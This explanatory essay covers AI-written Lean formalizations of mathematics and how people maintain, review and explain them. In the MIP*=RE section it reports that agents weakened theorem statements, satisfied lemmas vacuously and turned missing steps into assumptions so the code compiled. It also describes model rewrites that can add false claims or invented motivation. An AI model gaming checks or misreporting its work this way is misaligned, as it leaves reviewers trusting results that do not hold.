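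By 2026, projects were routinely making repairs. An updater at Tau Ceti checks every hour for the newest version of Mathlib that built successfully. It opens one update, and AI workers repair Tau Ceti's code until everything compiles and passes review. The target version stays fixed while they work because Mathlib might change again before they finish.

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, describe a similar arrangement. When a proposed change doesn't compile, a repair agent starts automatically and receives the error messages. After five repairs in a row it stops, and a person takes over. The agent is instructed not to weaken a theorem's statement to make the code compile. Without this rule, it could make a lemma compile by adding whatever assumption the proof now lacked.

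### Throwing the code away

A recipient who wants more than a one-off verification has to decide what to do with code that falls short of Mathlib's standards, and one team decided to start again.

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions is densest. Her proof constructs a "magic" function that meets conditions Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had set out in 2003. Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska began to formalize the proof in March 2024. Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., completed the final stages in February 2026.

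*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant milestone. But Avigad and colleagues accuse Math, Inc. of trying to "hijack" the project, and write that it demonstrated the technology but otherwise "contributed nothing to mathematics". By their account, the original team tried to clean up the AI-generated code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw the code away. The team is now writing a better version, still with plenty of help from AI. In September, Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026) described Hariharan as leading the effort.

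Rewriting a proof from scratch is less risky than rewriting a working program. Experienced programmers often warn against rewriting programs because the old code may contain fixes for problems that nobody wrote down. With a proof, Lean can check the new version against the same statement. Rewriting also lets people choose new definitions, which are otherwise hard to change once thousands of lines depend on them.

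Starting again isn't always the better choice. In September 2025, the team formalizing the prime number theorem, which describes how common the primes are, planned to clean up an AI-written proof of a stronger version and add it to their project, according to a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive. Avigad and colleagues don't report how long the sphere-packing team spent on either approach, so their example doesn't show when rewriting becomes faster than cleaning up.

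### A separate library for AI-written mathematics

Tau Ceti's developers accept AI-written code but keep it out of Mathlib. Two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, are helping to set up the project. People write roadmaps, which are plans for formalizing whole areas of mathematics, and other people review them. AI agents write all the Lean code and review one another's work. A person who finds a fault can report it but leaves the fix to an agent.

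The reviewing agents follow rubrics written by people, which cover correctness, generality, reuse and naming, among other things. The rubrics include checks for mistranslations, for statements that are true for trivial reasons, and for "pushing around the lump in the carpet", where an agent moves a difficulty to another part of the argument without resolving it. A contribution can normally add at most 3,000 lines, and a new file can have at most 1,250. The developers have built a system that starts reviews automatically, but in early December it was switched off, so contributors were running reviews themselves.

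Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions but doesn't submit its code to Mathlib, though Mathlib's contributors are free to adapt it. Its developers aim for code that is correct and reusable, and explicitly leave curating and clarifying mathematics to people. They also promise to delete material that gets in the way of a student's project.

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a more permissive arrangement called "merely true". In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman describes it as a library that would accept AI-generated mathematics as long as it came with proofs, regardless of duplication, generality or documentation.

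Anyone can import Tau Ceti, and its developers advise using only tagged versions, which have generally had a security audit. There is little public evidence so far that many people import it. In August 2026, Reservoir's *TauCeti*, the library's page in a registry of Lean packages, listed two packages that depended on the library. That count leaves out projects outside the registry, and more people may have started using the library since. Still, it shows that a library can grow to millions of lines before many others rely on it.

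### Axiom's formalization of the Stacks Project

On 4 November 2026 the company Axiom released an even larger library all at once. It is a Lean version of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong started in 2005. The original has about 7,500 pages and hundreds of contributors. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* puts the Lean version at some 16 million lines, or more than 2,000 per page of the original.

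The Stacks Project is unusually well suited to this treatment because it was already organised rather like software. Every result has a permanent four-character tag, every theorem has a proof, and each step cites the tags it depends on. Axiom's code links its declarations to these tags, so a reader can find the passage that corresponds to a Lean theorem.

Axiom calls the result the largest "integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics" ever built. It credits swarms of AI agents working in parallel, and stresses the need for clean abstractions and stable interfaces. The size and the tags are facts about the release, but calling the library reusable is a prediction that other people will be able to build on it, and an announcement published on release day couldn't offer any evidence for that.

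Such evidence would come from outside projects that import the library and prove something new without first rewriting its definitions. It would also help to know how quickly the library is updated after Mathlib changes.

### The argument that a poor formalization is worse than none

If nobody uses these libraries, their developers will have wasted a lot of money. Avigad and colleagues worry more about poor formalizations, writing that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all."

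They argue that formally checking theorems that were never seriously in doubt, such as Fermat's Last Theorem and Viazovska's result on sphere packing, adds little to anyone's confidence in them. The benefit has to come from how mathematicians can use the formal version, such as to look for generalisations, find connections between fields or improve the concepts. Code that nobody can use in these ways is worth very little, however hard it was to produce.

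Avigad and colleagues fear that a rushed project would discourage good research, disrupt the habits and norms that research relies on, and set the field back by decades. If the project failed conspicuously, it might be hard to get support for a second attempt.

They don't apply this to every machine-written proof. They accept that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did something important, since it left little doubt about a new theorem whose written proof is mostly incomprehensible. They also praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Other mathematicians went on to build on both results.

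The first part of this argument is convincing, and even people who want to move fast accept much of it. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) calls for formalizing all known mathematics, which by one estimate would take 10 billion lines. Yet Asher concedes that Anthropic's Fermat code would be hard to build on, because it proves many prerequisites only in the special cases it needs. Asher wants one public library that defines each concept once.

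Asher argues for speed because separate projects keep rebuilding the same foundations. The unit distance result has a short new argument that relies on class field theory, a large body of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A Lean proof that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while a complete proof took 1.2 million. A good shared library would have saved most of that work, so delay also creates extra work.

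The claim of lasting harm has less support. The sphere-packing team kept working after Math, Inc. announced its result, and so did Buzzard after Anthropic finished its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But these are experienced people with established projects. A student choosing a topic, or a funder deciding whether to pay for a second formalization of the same theorem, might react differently.

### If proofs are cheap to replace

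Someone in the Zulip Chat Archive asked those who insist on tidy code to consider a copy of Mathlib that accepts badly written proofs, with AI adding new ones and updating the old ones, and enough money to keep the AI running. They asked, "How does it collapse, if it collapses at all?" The contributor had noticed that many people thought such a library was a bad idea, but couldn't produce a coherent argument against it.

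Lean's design makes this a strong objection. If an update breaks an ugly proof, an AI system can delete it and write another, and nobody who cites the theorem has to change anything. Mathlib's maintainers want proofs that rarely break because people have had to do the repairs. If a repair costs a few cents and needs no human attention, stable statements matter much more than tidy proofs.

But this argument applies only to proofs. Other people's code depends directly on definitions and public lemmas, so an AI system can't replace those without breaking that code. Definitions made up more than 60% of the Lean code in the Galois project. The worst faults that Ilin and Nugent's reviewer found were also in the definitions, so regenerating every proof would not have fixed them.

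When Mathlib redesigns one of its definitions, a library that depends on it may have to restate its theorems. Somebody then has to check that the new statements mean the same as the old ones. Lean's kernel can't do this, so maintenance shifts from repairing proofs to comparing statements, which is much harder to automate reliably.

Keeping proofs working also takes computing time. Asher reports that Anthropic's Fermat code takes about five and a half hours to build, even on a very large machine. The module system can spare users a rebuild when only a proof changes, but updating Lean itself means recompiling everything.

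### What a long-running project found

Lu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this question because they kept a detailed history of a library written entirely by agents. They formalized a theorem about a test in which a referee questions two players who share quantum entanglement but can't communicate, and checks whether their answers fit a single polynomial. According to the theorem, such polynomials approximately describe the strategies of players who usually pass. The result is part of the proof of MIP\* = RE, a major theorem about what a referee can verify by questioning entangled players.

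The agents completed the formal proof in 63 days, and the finished library had 126,367 lines. Left to themselves, they tended to create duplicate constructions and incompatible versions of the same object. They also changed statements to make them easier to prove, which Lu and colleagues call statement drift.

In one case, the paper's proof required operators, called projectors, that were close to a given measurement on the same space. A projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space could satisfy the agent's version of the lemma, so it compiled but was useless for the next step. In another case, the paper proved that two expressions were equal, but the agent defined the first as the second instead of proving they were equal.

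On 29 April, 114 of the 283 statements the project was tracking were still incomplete, even though the only remaining `sorry` was in the main theorem. In many places, agents had turned a missing step into an assumption, so anyone who used the lemma had to prove that step themselves. Restoring the intended statements at first made the project look further from finished, because it raised the number of `sorry`s from one to ten. The number reached zero in May.

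This supports the emphasis on statements, but it also shows that agents need supervision to keep statements stable. People resolved disagreements between the paper and the code, and audited the final definitions. The project's closed proposals and issues received 21,651 review comments and reports, many of them automated. About 55% were about the mathematics and its agreement with the paper, and another 32% were about explanation and library design.

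Lu and colleagues have since imported the library to formalize a second component of MIP\* = RE. The formalization took newer models about 300 hours. During that work, they also improved the original theorem's error bound by changing only the final step of its proof, not the long inductive argument. Thomas Vidick, who had advised them on setting up comparator but wasn't a coauthor of the paper, then used the library to complete a formal proof of MIP\* = RE.

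So AI-written code can support further research, at least when people supervise it closely and agents spend a lot of effort on review. The project doesn't show whether an untidy library would have worked as well, because its agents kept removing duplicates and abandoned attempts. It also covers only months of development, whereas Mathlib's maintainers have had to deal with years of changes.

A fair test would be to maintain two libraries with the same public statements, one tidy and one untidy, through a year of Mathlib updates and compare the computing time and human attention each needed. If both needed similar amounts, Mathlib's standards for proofs would be hard to justify by maintenance alone. Until such a test is done, a team with limited review time should check definitions and public statements first.

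## Turning a checked proof into an explanation people can read

Tidy definitions and lemmas help people who want to use a proof, but not always people who want to know why the theorem is true. The Lean proof of `infinitely_many_primes` is short and cites a sensible lemma, but a reader can follow every line and still wonder why anyone would think of *N*! + 1. The proof needs a number that no prime up to *N* divides, and adding 1 to a number that they all divide is an easy way to get one. Lean can check the proof without this explanation, so it doesn't appear in the code.

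Proofs on paper can leave the same gap. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls starting graduate school in 1985, when his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. Fortnow worked on it for many hours, until he felt he had checked every step. When he started to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition, which Fortnow could not give.

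*A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics* (Dong, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from probability. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. If two quantities are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. A rigorous proof is easy to write down, but mathematicians are guided by a picture of Pythagoras' theorem, with the two quantities as the perpendicular sides of a triangle. The picture is not a proof, but it suggests why the formula can fail for dependent quantities, since the sides may no longer be at right angles.

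Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, calls a text that supplies this kind of understanding a "motivated explanation". Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, wants universities to give such explanations the sort of credit they have given to new proofs. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, whereas a proof can begin with the definition. The explanation can also start from a slightly wrong idea and then correct it. An author can test a draft by asking whether the reader can see where each new idea comes from. This takes judgement, and Sanderson accepts that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations."

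### Levels and numbered steps

In 1983 the mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed writing proofs in levels, from the top down. The top level gives the main line of the argument and can rely on objects that the author hasn't constructed yet. Each lower level supplies what the one above took for granted. Here is the earlier proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, arranged in this way:

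- **Level 1.** Given *N*, look for a number *M* with two properties. No prime up to *N* divides it, and at least one of its prime factors leaves remainder 3. That factor is then a prime of the right kind, and it is larger than *N*.
- **Level 2.** The number *M* = 4 × *N*! − 1 has both properties. A prime up to *N* divides 4 × *N*!, so if it also divided *M* it would divide 1. *M* leaves remainder 3, and every number that leaves remainder 3 has a prime factor that does too.
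- **Level 3.** To prove that last claim, note that such a number is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3. If they all left remainder 1, so would their product, because (4*j* + 1)(4*k* + 1) = 4(4*jk* + *j* + *k*) + 1.

A reader who stops after the first level already knows the strategy. The formula for *M* comes only after the reader knows what *M* is for, as Sanderson asks of definitions.

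The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a stricter format in 1995 and returned to it in 2012. Every step has a number, and its proof is either a short justification or a list of smaller numbered steps. Each justification names the earlier steps it uses:

```
Let M = 4 × N! − 1.
1. Some prime factor p of M leaves remainder 3.
   1.1  M leaves remainder 3.
        By the definition of M.
   1.2  Every prime factor of M leaves remainder 1 or 3.
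        By 1.1, M is odd, so its factors are odd.
   1.3  If all the factors of a product leave remainder 1,
        so does the product.
        (4j + 1)(4k + 1) = 4(4jk + j + k) + 1.
   1.4  Step 1 holds.
        Otherwise 1.2 and 1.3 would contradict 1.1.
2. p is larger than N.
   2.1  If p were at most N, it would divide 4 × N!.
        p would be one of the numbers multiplied in N!.
   2.2  Step 2 holds.
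        Otherwise p would divide 1, by 2.1, since it divides M.
3. The theorem holds.
   By 1 and 2.
```

On a screen, a reader can start with steps 1 to 3 and open only the ones that seem doubtful. Lamport recommends dividing a proof until each piece takes two or three lines, according to *Proof maintenance*, a post on John D. Cook's website. According to the post, this also shows which parts need to change when someone wants to prove a related theorem. Suppose we want primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and we start from 4 × *N*! + 1. Step 2 still works, but step 1 fails, since 21 leaves remainder 1 while its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. The new theorem is true, but its proof needs a different *M*.

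Lamport's format is close to a well-organised Lean proof, in which inline claims have their own nested proofs. It is excellent for checking an argument but weaker as an explanation, because the first line introduces *M* without giving a reason. Lean now does the checking, so someone with a machine-written proof usually needs Leron's top level more than Lamport's smallest steps.

### Blueprints and layered websites

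Many Lean projects combine the two approaches in a blueprint, a web document that gives the proof in ordinary mathematical language and links each definition and lemma to its Lean declaration. The blueprint software also draws a dependency graph with a box for each result, arrows from it to the results that use it, and colours that show what Lean has checked so far.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment used a blueprint as a plan, so people wrote the explanation before most of the code. With a machine-written proof, somebody may have to write the explanation from the finished code. AI can help produce blueprints. *AINTLIB*, an AI-reviewed number theory library built with Claude Code, has one for each of its projects.

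Other tools let people browse the formal proof itself. Naskręcki's *Machine-checked proofs, opened up for reading* offers a website where readers can trace dependencies, inspect tactics and switch between exact formulas and more readable notation without installing a proof assistant. One collection on the site contains 245 supporting statements for an unfinished attempt to prove facts about √2 raised to the power √2.

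A map of 245 statements shows what a result depends on, but it is much less useful for finding the main idea, because every arrow looks the same. In the proof about remainders, "*M* is odd" and "a product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1" would get the same kind of box, though only the second is much of an idea. Software can confirm that the Lean declaration named in a blueprint link exists, but a person still has to check that the blueprint's text states the same result.

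Dong and colleagues have built a prototype that presents the ideas of a proof before the details. It covers the Weil conjectures, which describe how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. The top level of the argument is that the conjectures would follow from a "Weil cohomology theory", a way of attaching algebraic data to the shapes that equations define, and that ℓ-adic cohomology is such a theory. The next level derives the key properties of ℓ-adic cohomology from a particular calculation and a general framework called the six operations. Further levels add detail until the proof is complete, and readers move between the levels on a website.

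This is essentially Leron's plan applied to a very long proof, and it shows how much an explanation depends on its lower levels. The slogan at the top is too strong if taken literally. A Weil cohomology theory gives most of the conjectures fairly directly, but the last, an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, needed a further argument that Pierre Deligne published in 1974. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that slogans are easy to get wrong, and suggest that this is one reason mathematicians seldom publish them. They hope AI will make it practical to connect each slogan to a checked proof.

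### How readers got on with AI-written papers

Mathematicians have complained a great deal about the papers in OpenAI's October release. Avigad and colleagues call most of them "impenetrable". Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says that most, perhaps all, were hard even for experts to read.

The most detailed report concerns the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation, assuming P ≠ NP. OpenAI's paper proves the conjecture, and Lean has checked the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. On the evening of the release, she wrote that much of the paper was unclear, that many citations were irrelevant,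 and that it relied on earlier work without discussing why that work still applied despite known impossibility results. She said it was "impossible to read it without AI help".

Moshkovitz made some progress by asking OpenAI's Astra model about the "noise gadget", a test used in the construction. She wanted reasonable statements of its completeness and soundness, which a programmer would call the gadget's interface. Roughly, completeness means that correct inputs pass the test, and soundness means that inputs which pass often enough must be close to correct. The proof depended on both properties, but she needed Astra to put together their statements from claims all over the paper.

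Fortnow thinks some of the people complaining forget how badly humans write. He gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs by reading only small parts of them, even after seeing its authors present it. Irit Dinur later found a much better proof. Fortnow didn't properly understand Håstad's result until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different kind of proof. People have written bad first versions before, but this time hundreds of manuscripts appeared at once, with no human author who had worked out the argument and could explain it.

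Readers can now ask a model for a better version. Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite the Unique Games paper, and thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, though it may be worse at finding them. Gasarch wondered why OpenAI hadn't asked Claude for better write-ups. Fortnow's verdict is encouraging, but it is one expert's impression, and he doesn't describe what Claude improved or say whether anyone compared the new version with the Lean proof.

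Others are rewriting the papers together. In late October, *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to improve the write-ups and complete their citations, and asked for volunteers to review the changes in each field.

These reports are experts' accounts of papers they chose to read, not results from controlled tests, so they can't show how much a rewrite helps a typical mathematician. A controlled test would give similar readers either the original or the rewrite, then ask them to state the main idea, adapt the method to a new case and find a deliberate mistake. The last task matters because a smoother text could make mistakes harder to notice.

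### Two results that people built on

Readers had more material to help them understand the two results that Avigad and colleagues praised, which concern unit distances and the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

Paul Erdős had conjectured that no arrangement of points has substantially more pairs one unit apart than a carefully scaled square grid. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, the number of such pairs in the grid grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model found arrangements with substantially more such pairs. Gasarch observed in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) that this was a counterexample and that the mathematics it needed was already known. This made the result easier to understand, because readers could concentrate on one construction. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Math Proof Verification* reports that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician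 who had caught an error in an earlier OpenAI claim, co-wrote a companion paper verifying the proof. That paper gave readers an account by people who knew the subject.

The result on zeta zeros shows in more detail what a usable explanation contains. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a certain line. The hypothesis was still unproved in August 2026, when Claude proved that at least two thirds of these zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning not repeated. The previous record was five twelfths. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) came with the paper, a Lean proof and a concise note for experts by two of the company's mathematicians. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, had also examined the paper.

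Claude found and wrote the argument in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, but Alpöge and Furman (2026) take responsibility for the text. They outline the whole proof before giving any details and explain which step earlier mathematicians could not complete. In a section on what the results are *not*, they point out that the proof's ingredients also hold for some functions that violate the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, so a specialist can see that the method won't prove the hypothesis without something new.

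The main idea improves on an argument that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973:

- Let *N* be the number of zeros in some range, counting a zero of multiplicity *m* as *m* zeros. Montgomery's method gives the total of a certain sum over all pairs of zeros, which is about 4*N*/3.
- A zero of multiplicity *m* pairs with itself and its copies in *m*² ways. If no other pair contributes a negative amount, the sum of *m*² over the distinct zeros is at most about 4*N*/3.
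- The quantity 2*m* − *m*² is 1 for a simple zero and at most 0 for a repeated one. Adding it up shows that there are at least 2*N* − 4*N*/3 = 2*N*/3 simple zeros.

The condition in the second step holds if every zero is on the line, but zeros off the line can contribute negative amounts. Claude's proof doesn't need the condition, because it arranges the contributions in a large matrix and gets the same bound from an inequality about the matrix's rank.

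Claude's proof was well presented, but Lamzouri (2026), in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, describes the argument as "technically intricate" and its main mechanism as "not immediately transparent". In September, Lamzouri replaced the matrix construction with a single inequality about functions, then applied a known version of Montgomery's theorem. This clearer argument also gave two new results that are not in Claude's paper. One is that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both.

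Other people also worked on the bounds. *More than 83.69% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) slightly improves the estimate for the share of distinct zeros. It cites a public repository dated 11 August, the day after Anthropic's announcement. The repository's title gives a figure of 67.3% for simple zeros on the critical line.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November then gave stronger results than Claude's theorem. It puts every nontrivial zero on the critical line, and it supplies the assumption behind an earlier result by Hung Bui and Roger Heath-Brown that at least 70.37% of the zeros are simple. But *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported on 20 November that Alpöge had released millions of lines of Lean and no written paper, and that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. At that point,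 a mathematician looking for a method to adapt could do more with Claude's weaker theorem.

### Rewriting a checked proof

Rewriting a proof can reveal that it establishes more than its author noticed. Sendov's conjecture is that if all the zeros of a polynomial lie within distance 1 of the origin, then each zero is within distance 1 of a critical point, where the derivative is zero. Lech Mazur used an AI tool to prove this, and Lean verified the proof. In *A digestion of the proof of Sendov’s conjecture*, Tao (2026) simplified the argument and related it to earlier work, which took several days and a lot of help from AI. The finished version is elementary, and it shows that the same argument proves a stronger conjecture by Phelps and Rodriguez, in which the distance is strictly less than 1 except in one known case.

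Someone starting from a checked Lean proof could work in this order:

1. **State the main idea.** Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, does this in two sentences for one of OpenAI's October results. The theorem is that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ. First, if five colours were enough, there would be a five-colouring that is "measurable" in a weak sense, which roughly means that its colours form reasonably well-behaved regions. Second, no such colouring exists. Gasarch had expected a computer search for a larger network of points, like the one behind the previous record, and this summary immediately shows that the proof takes a different approach.
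2. **Choose the few lemmas worth naming.** These are the facts that a reader needs in order to follow the plan. The proof about remainders has one, that a number leaving remainder 3 has a prime factor that does too. For the Unique Games paper, the noise gadget's completeness and soundness would be good candidates.
3. **Leave out routine steps.** The length of the Lean code is a poor guide to which steps are routine. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from a proof about randomised algorithms. It is obvious to any expert that a simple combination of fast computations is also fast, but this is very complicated to formalize. An explanation can omit it. The same proof needs *n*ᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1, which fails for small *n*. That takes little effort to state, and the text should at least mention that short inputs need separate treatment.
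4. **Link each claim to the code.** Where a sentence has no formal counterpart, the author should make that clear.
5. **Check the text against the code.** Someone who hasn't seen the Lean statements should translate the claims in the explanation into Lean, then try to derive them from the existing theorems.

For the proof about remainders, the links could look like this:

| In the explanation | In Lean |
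|---|---|
| Infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 | The theorem `infinitely_many_three_mod_four` |
| A number that leaves remainder 3 has a prime factor that does too | The lemma `exists_factor_three_mod_four` |
| No prime up to *N* divides 4 × *N*! − 1 | An inline claim, so the link has to go to a line of the proof |
| We want a number that small primes can't divide | Nothing, because this is motivation |

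The check in the last step is short when the text and the code agree:

```
example (n : ℕ) (h : n % 4 = 3) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p ∧ p ∣ n ∧ p % 4 = 3 :=
  exists_factor_three_mod_four n h
```

Here `n % 4` is the remainder when *n* is divided by 4. The first two lines translate the sentence in the explanation, and the last line cites the existing lemma. If the code compiles, the translated claim is no stronger than what Lean has already checked.

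### How a fluent rewrite can mislead

Suppose a model rewrites the proof to include the claim that *every* prime factor of *M* leaves remainder 3. The sentence reads well and the conclusion still follows from it, but the claim is false. For *N* = 4, *M* is 95, which is 5 × 19, and 5 leaves remainder 1. The Lean file still compiles because nobody has changed it. The fifth step would catch this mistake because the stronger claim has no proof.

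A rewrite can also drop a condition such as "for sufficiently long inputs", or replace a doubtful step with a different argument without saying so. The new argument may be correct, but it no longer explains the original proof. The written proofs that diverge from their Lean code have the same problem. An author can avoid it by saying where the new text departs from the old.

Invented motivation is harder to detect. A model asked why a proof uses a certain construction can give a plausible reason that has nothing to do with how the proof works. Lean can't check a sentence like "this is the natural choice", because the sentence isn't a mathematical claim. An expert can apply Sanderson's test to it and then ask what happens with a different choice. In the proof about remainders, replacing −1 with +1 makes step 1 fail, so the subtraction matters.

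Readers are more likely to notice a gap in a proof when the writing is bad. Moshkovitz noticed that the Unique Games paper didn't explain why it could use certain earlier results. A smoother version might cite them "by a standard argument", and fewer readers would question it. Fortnow recalls the computer scientist Noam Nisan remarking that a badly written proof leads to better understanding, because the reader has to work out the details. Fortnow doesn't accept this as an excuse for writing badly. But he assumes that a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise, a habit worth applying to any rewrite, however clear.

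## Deciding whether a proof has been understood

What readers can do with a proof afterwards is a more reliable sign of understanding than feeling that they understand it or having checked every step. A clear explanation can produce that feeling in readers who don't understand the proof. Readers can also check every step without understanding it, as Fortnow discovered when Sipser asked him for the intuition behind Håstad's manuscript.

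### Four working tests

Take the proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, which looks for a prime factor of *M* = 4 × *N*! − 1. Someone who understands it should be able to do four things:

1. **State the idea.** *M* leaves remainder 3 and no prime up to *N* divides it, so it must have a prime factor that is both large and of the right kind.
2. **Say where the proof uses each hypothesis.** For example, the lemma `exists_prime_factor` assumes that *n* is greater than 1. Its smallest-divisor proof needs this so that *n* has at least one divisor above 1, namely *n* itself.
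3. **Adapt the argument to a new case.** With 3 in place of 4, the number 3 × *N*! − 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Its prime factors can't all leave remainder 1, so infinitely many primes leave remainder 2.
4. **Predict what fails when an assumption changes.** With 5 in place of 4, the number leaves remainder 4, but its prime factors need not. For *N* = 4 it is 119, or 7 × 17, and both factors leave remainder 2. The original argument works because odd primes have only two possible remainders when divided by 4.

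The second test can distinguish two proofs of the same statement. For example, the lemma about prime factors also holds for 0. The smallest-divisor proof still works, because the smallest divisor of 0 above 1 is 2, but the proof by induction fails, because 0 is neither prime nor a product of two smaller numbers above 1.

Lean will show which step breaks, so the exercise tests understanding only if readers predict the step before running Lean and can give a reason for their prediction.

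People also understand the same mathematics in different ways, so they may pass different tests. Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including as a rate of change, as the slope of a tangent and as the best straight-line approximation near a point. A student who pictures a slope can see where a derivative is zero, but may need the formal definition to prove anything about it.

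### What a programmer has to know

As part of a doctoral thesis that also studied software, Letovsky analysed transcripts of programmers thinking aloud during maintenance, that is, while changing an existing program. This work requires knowledge much like that in the four tests.

| Test | Question about a proof | Question about a program |
|---|---|---|
| State the idea | Why does *M* have a suitable prime factor? | How does the program find the shortest route? |
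| Locate the hypotheses | Which step needs *n* to be above 1? | Which line relies on the list being in order? |
| Adapt it | Does the argument work with 3 in place of 4? | Can the program handle a second currency? |
| Predict a failure | What goes wrong with 5? | What happens if two people save at once? |

Programmers can often change one part of a program safely without understanding the rest, and the same is true of a well-organised proof. The agents that formalized part of MIP\* = RE improved its error bound by changing only the final step. A successful change is therefore evidence that whoever made it understands the changed part and what it relies on, which may be much less than the whole argument.

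Letovsky's program for understanding other programs looked for familiar patterns, and expert mathematicians do something similar. Thurston describes skimming several paragraphs in a field he knows until he recognises the idea behind them. He could then often write out the details himself more easily than he could follow the author's version. He compares this to plugging in a new toaster without reading its 16-page manual.

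In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick in the solutions to two very different problems from OpenAI's October release. The trick replaces a geometric space with a related object from another field, ergodic theory. Sauer called both solutions "deeply creative". A reader who didn't know the trick would have found it harder to see what they had in common.

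Machine-generated proofs may have the fewest familiar patterns when the proofs are complex, which is when readers most need them. Li and colleagues found that AI proofs of Euclid's propositions were more likely to diverge from the human versions when the propositions had more complex proofs. They compared only which earlier results each proof cited, so this is indirect evidence about how recognisable the arguments were.

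### A proof that passed every check

The dispute about understanding became much sharper on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The release also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader version, according to Yates (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

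People settled within a day whether the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several independent kernels accepted it. At the end of the announcement, the communities say they look forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

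Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also said he had deliberately made the proof long and bet that most of it was unnecessary, so its length is poor evidence that the main idea is complicated.

McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard's summary of the situation: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

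Specialists already have a good version of the fourth test for this proof. The corresponding hypothesis is false for some zeta-like functions, so any correct proof must use a property that those functions lack. Someone who understands Alpöge's proof should be able to name that property and point to the step that fails without it.

### Proof as a social process

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis would not have expected mathematicians to accept such a proof so quickly. In their 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that a proof is a message from one person to others. It becomes knowledge when mathematicians read it, criticise it, take it apart, generalise it and use its ideas in their own work. Until then the theorem is only a candidate for belief. Human attention is limited, so this process also filters out work that nobody finds interesting.

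The thesis explains why, in ordinary mathematics, people who try to reuse an argument often find mistakes that referees missed. A theorem that has survived many attempts at reuse deserves more confidence than one that has only appeared in a journal.

However, it doesn't describe how people came to believe the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" before anybody had read the argument. Their checking was still social in one sense, since experts examined the formal statement and many people repeated the tests on different machines with different software. But they were checking the statement and the tools, and nobody had begun the parts of the 1979 process that concern the argument itself.

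DeMillo and Lipton have since put more weight on usefulness. They object that formal statements can be wrong and checkers can have bugs, but they also argue that even if everything worked perfectly, a proof would be valuable because people can learn its techniques and adapt them to other problems. They put a manuscript's usefulness at "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking from it, and compare such a result to a supercomputer's calculation of the trillionth digit of π.

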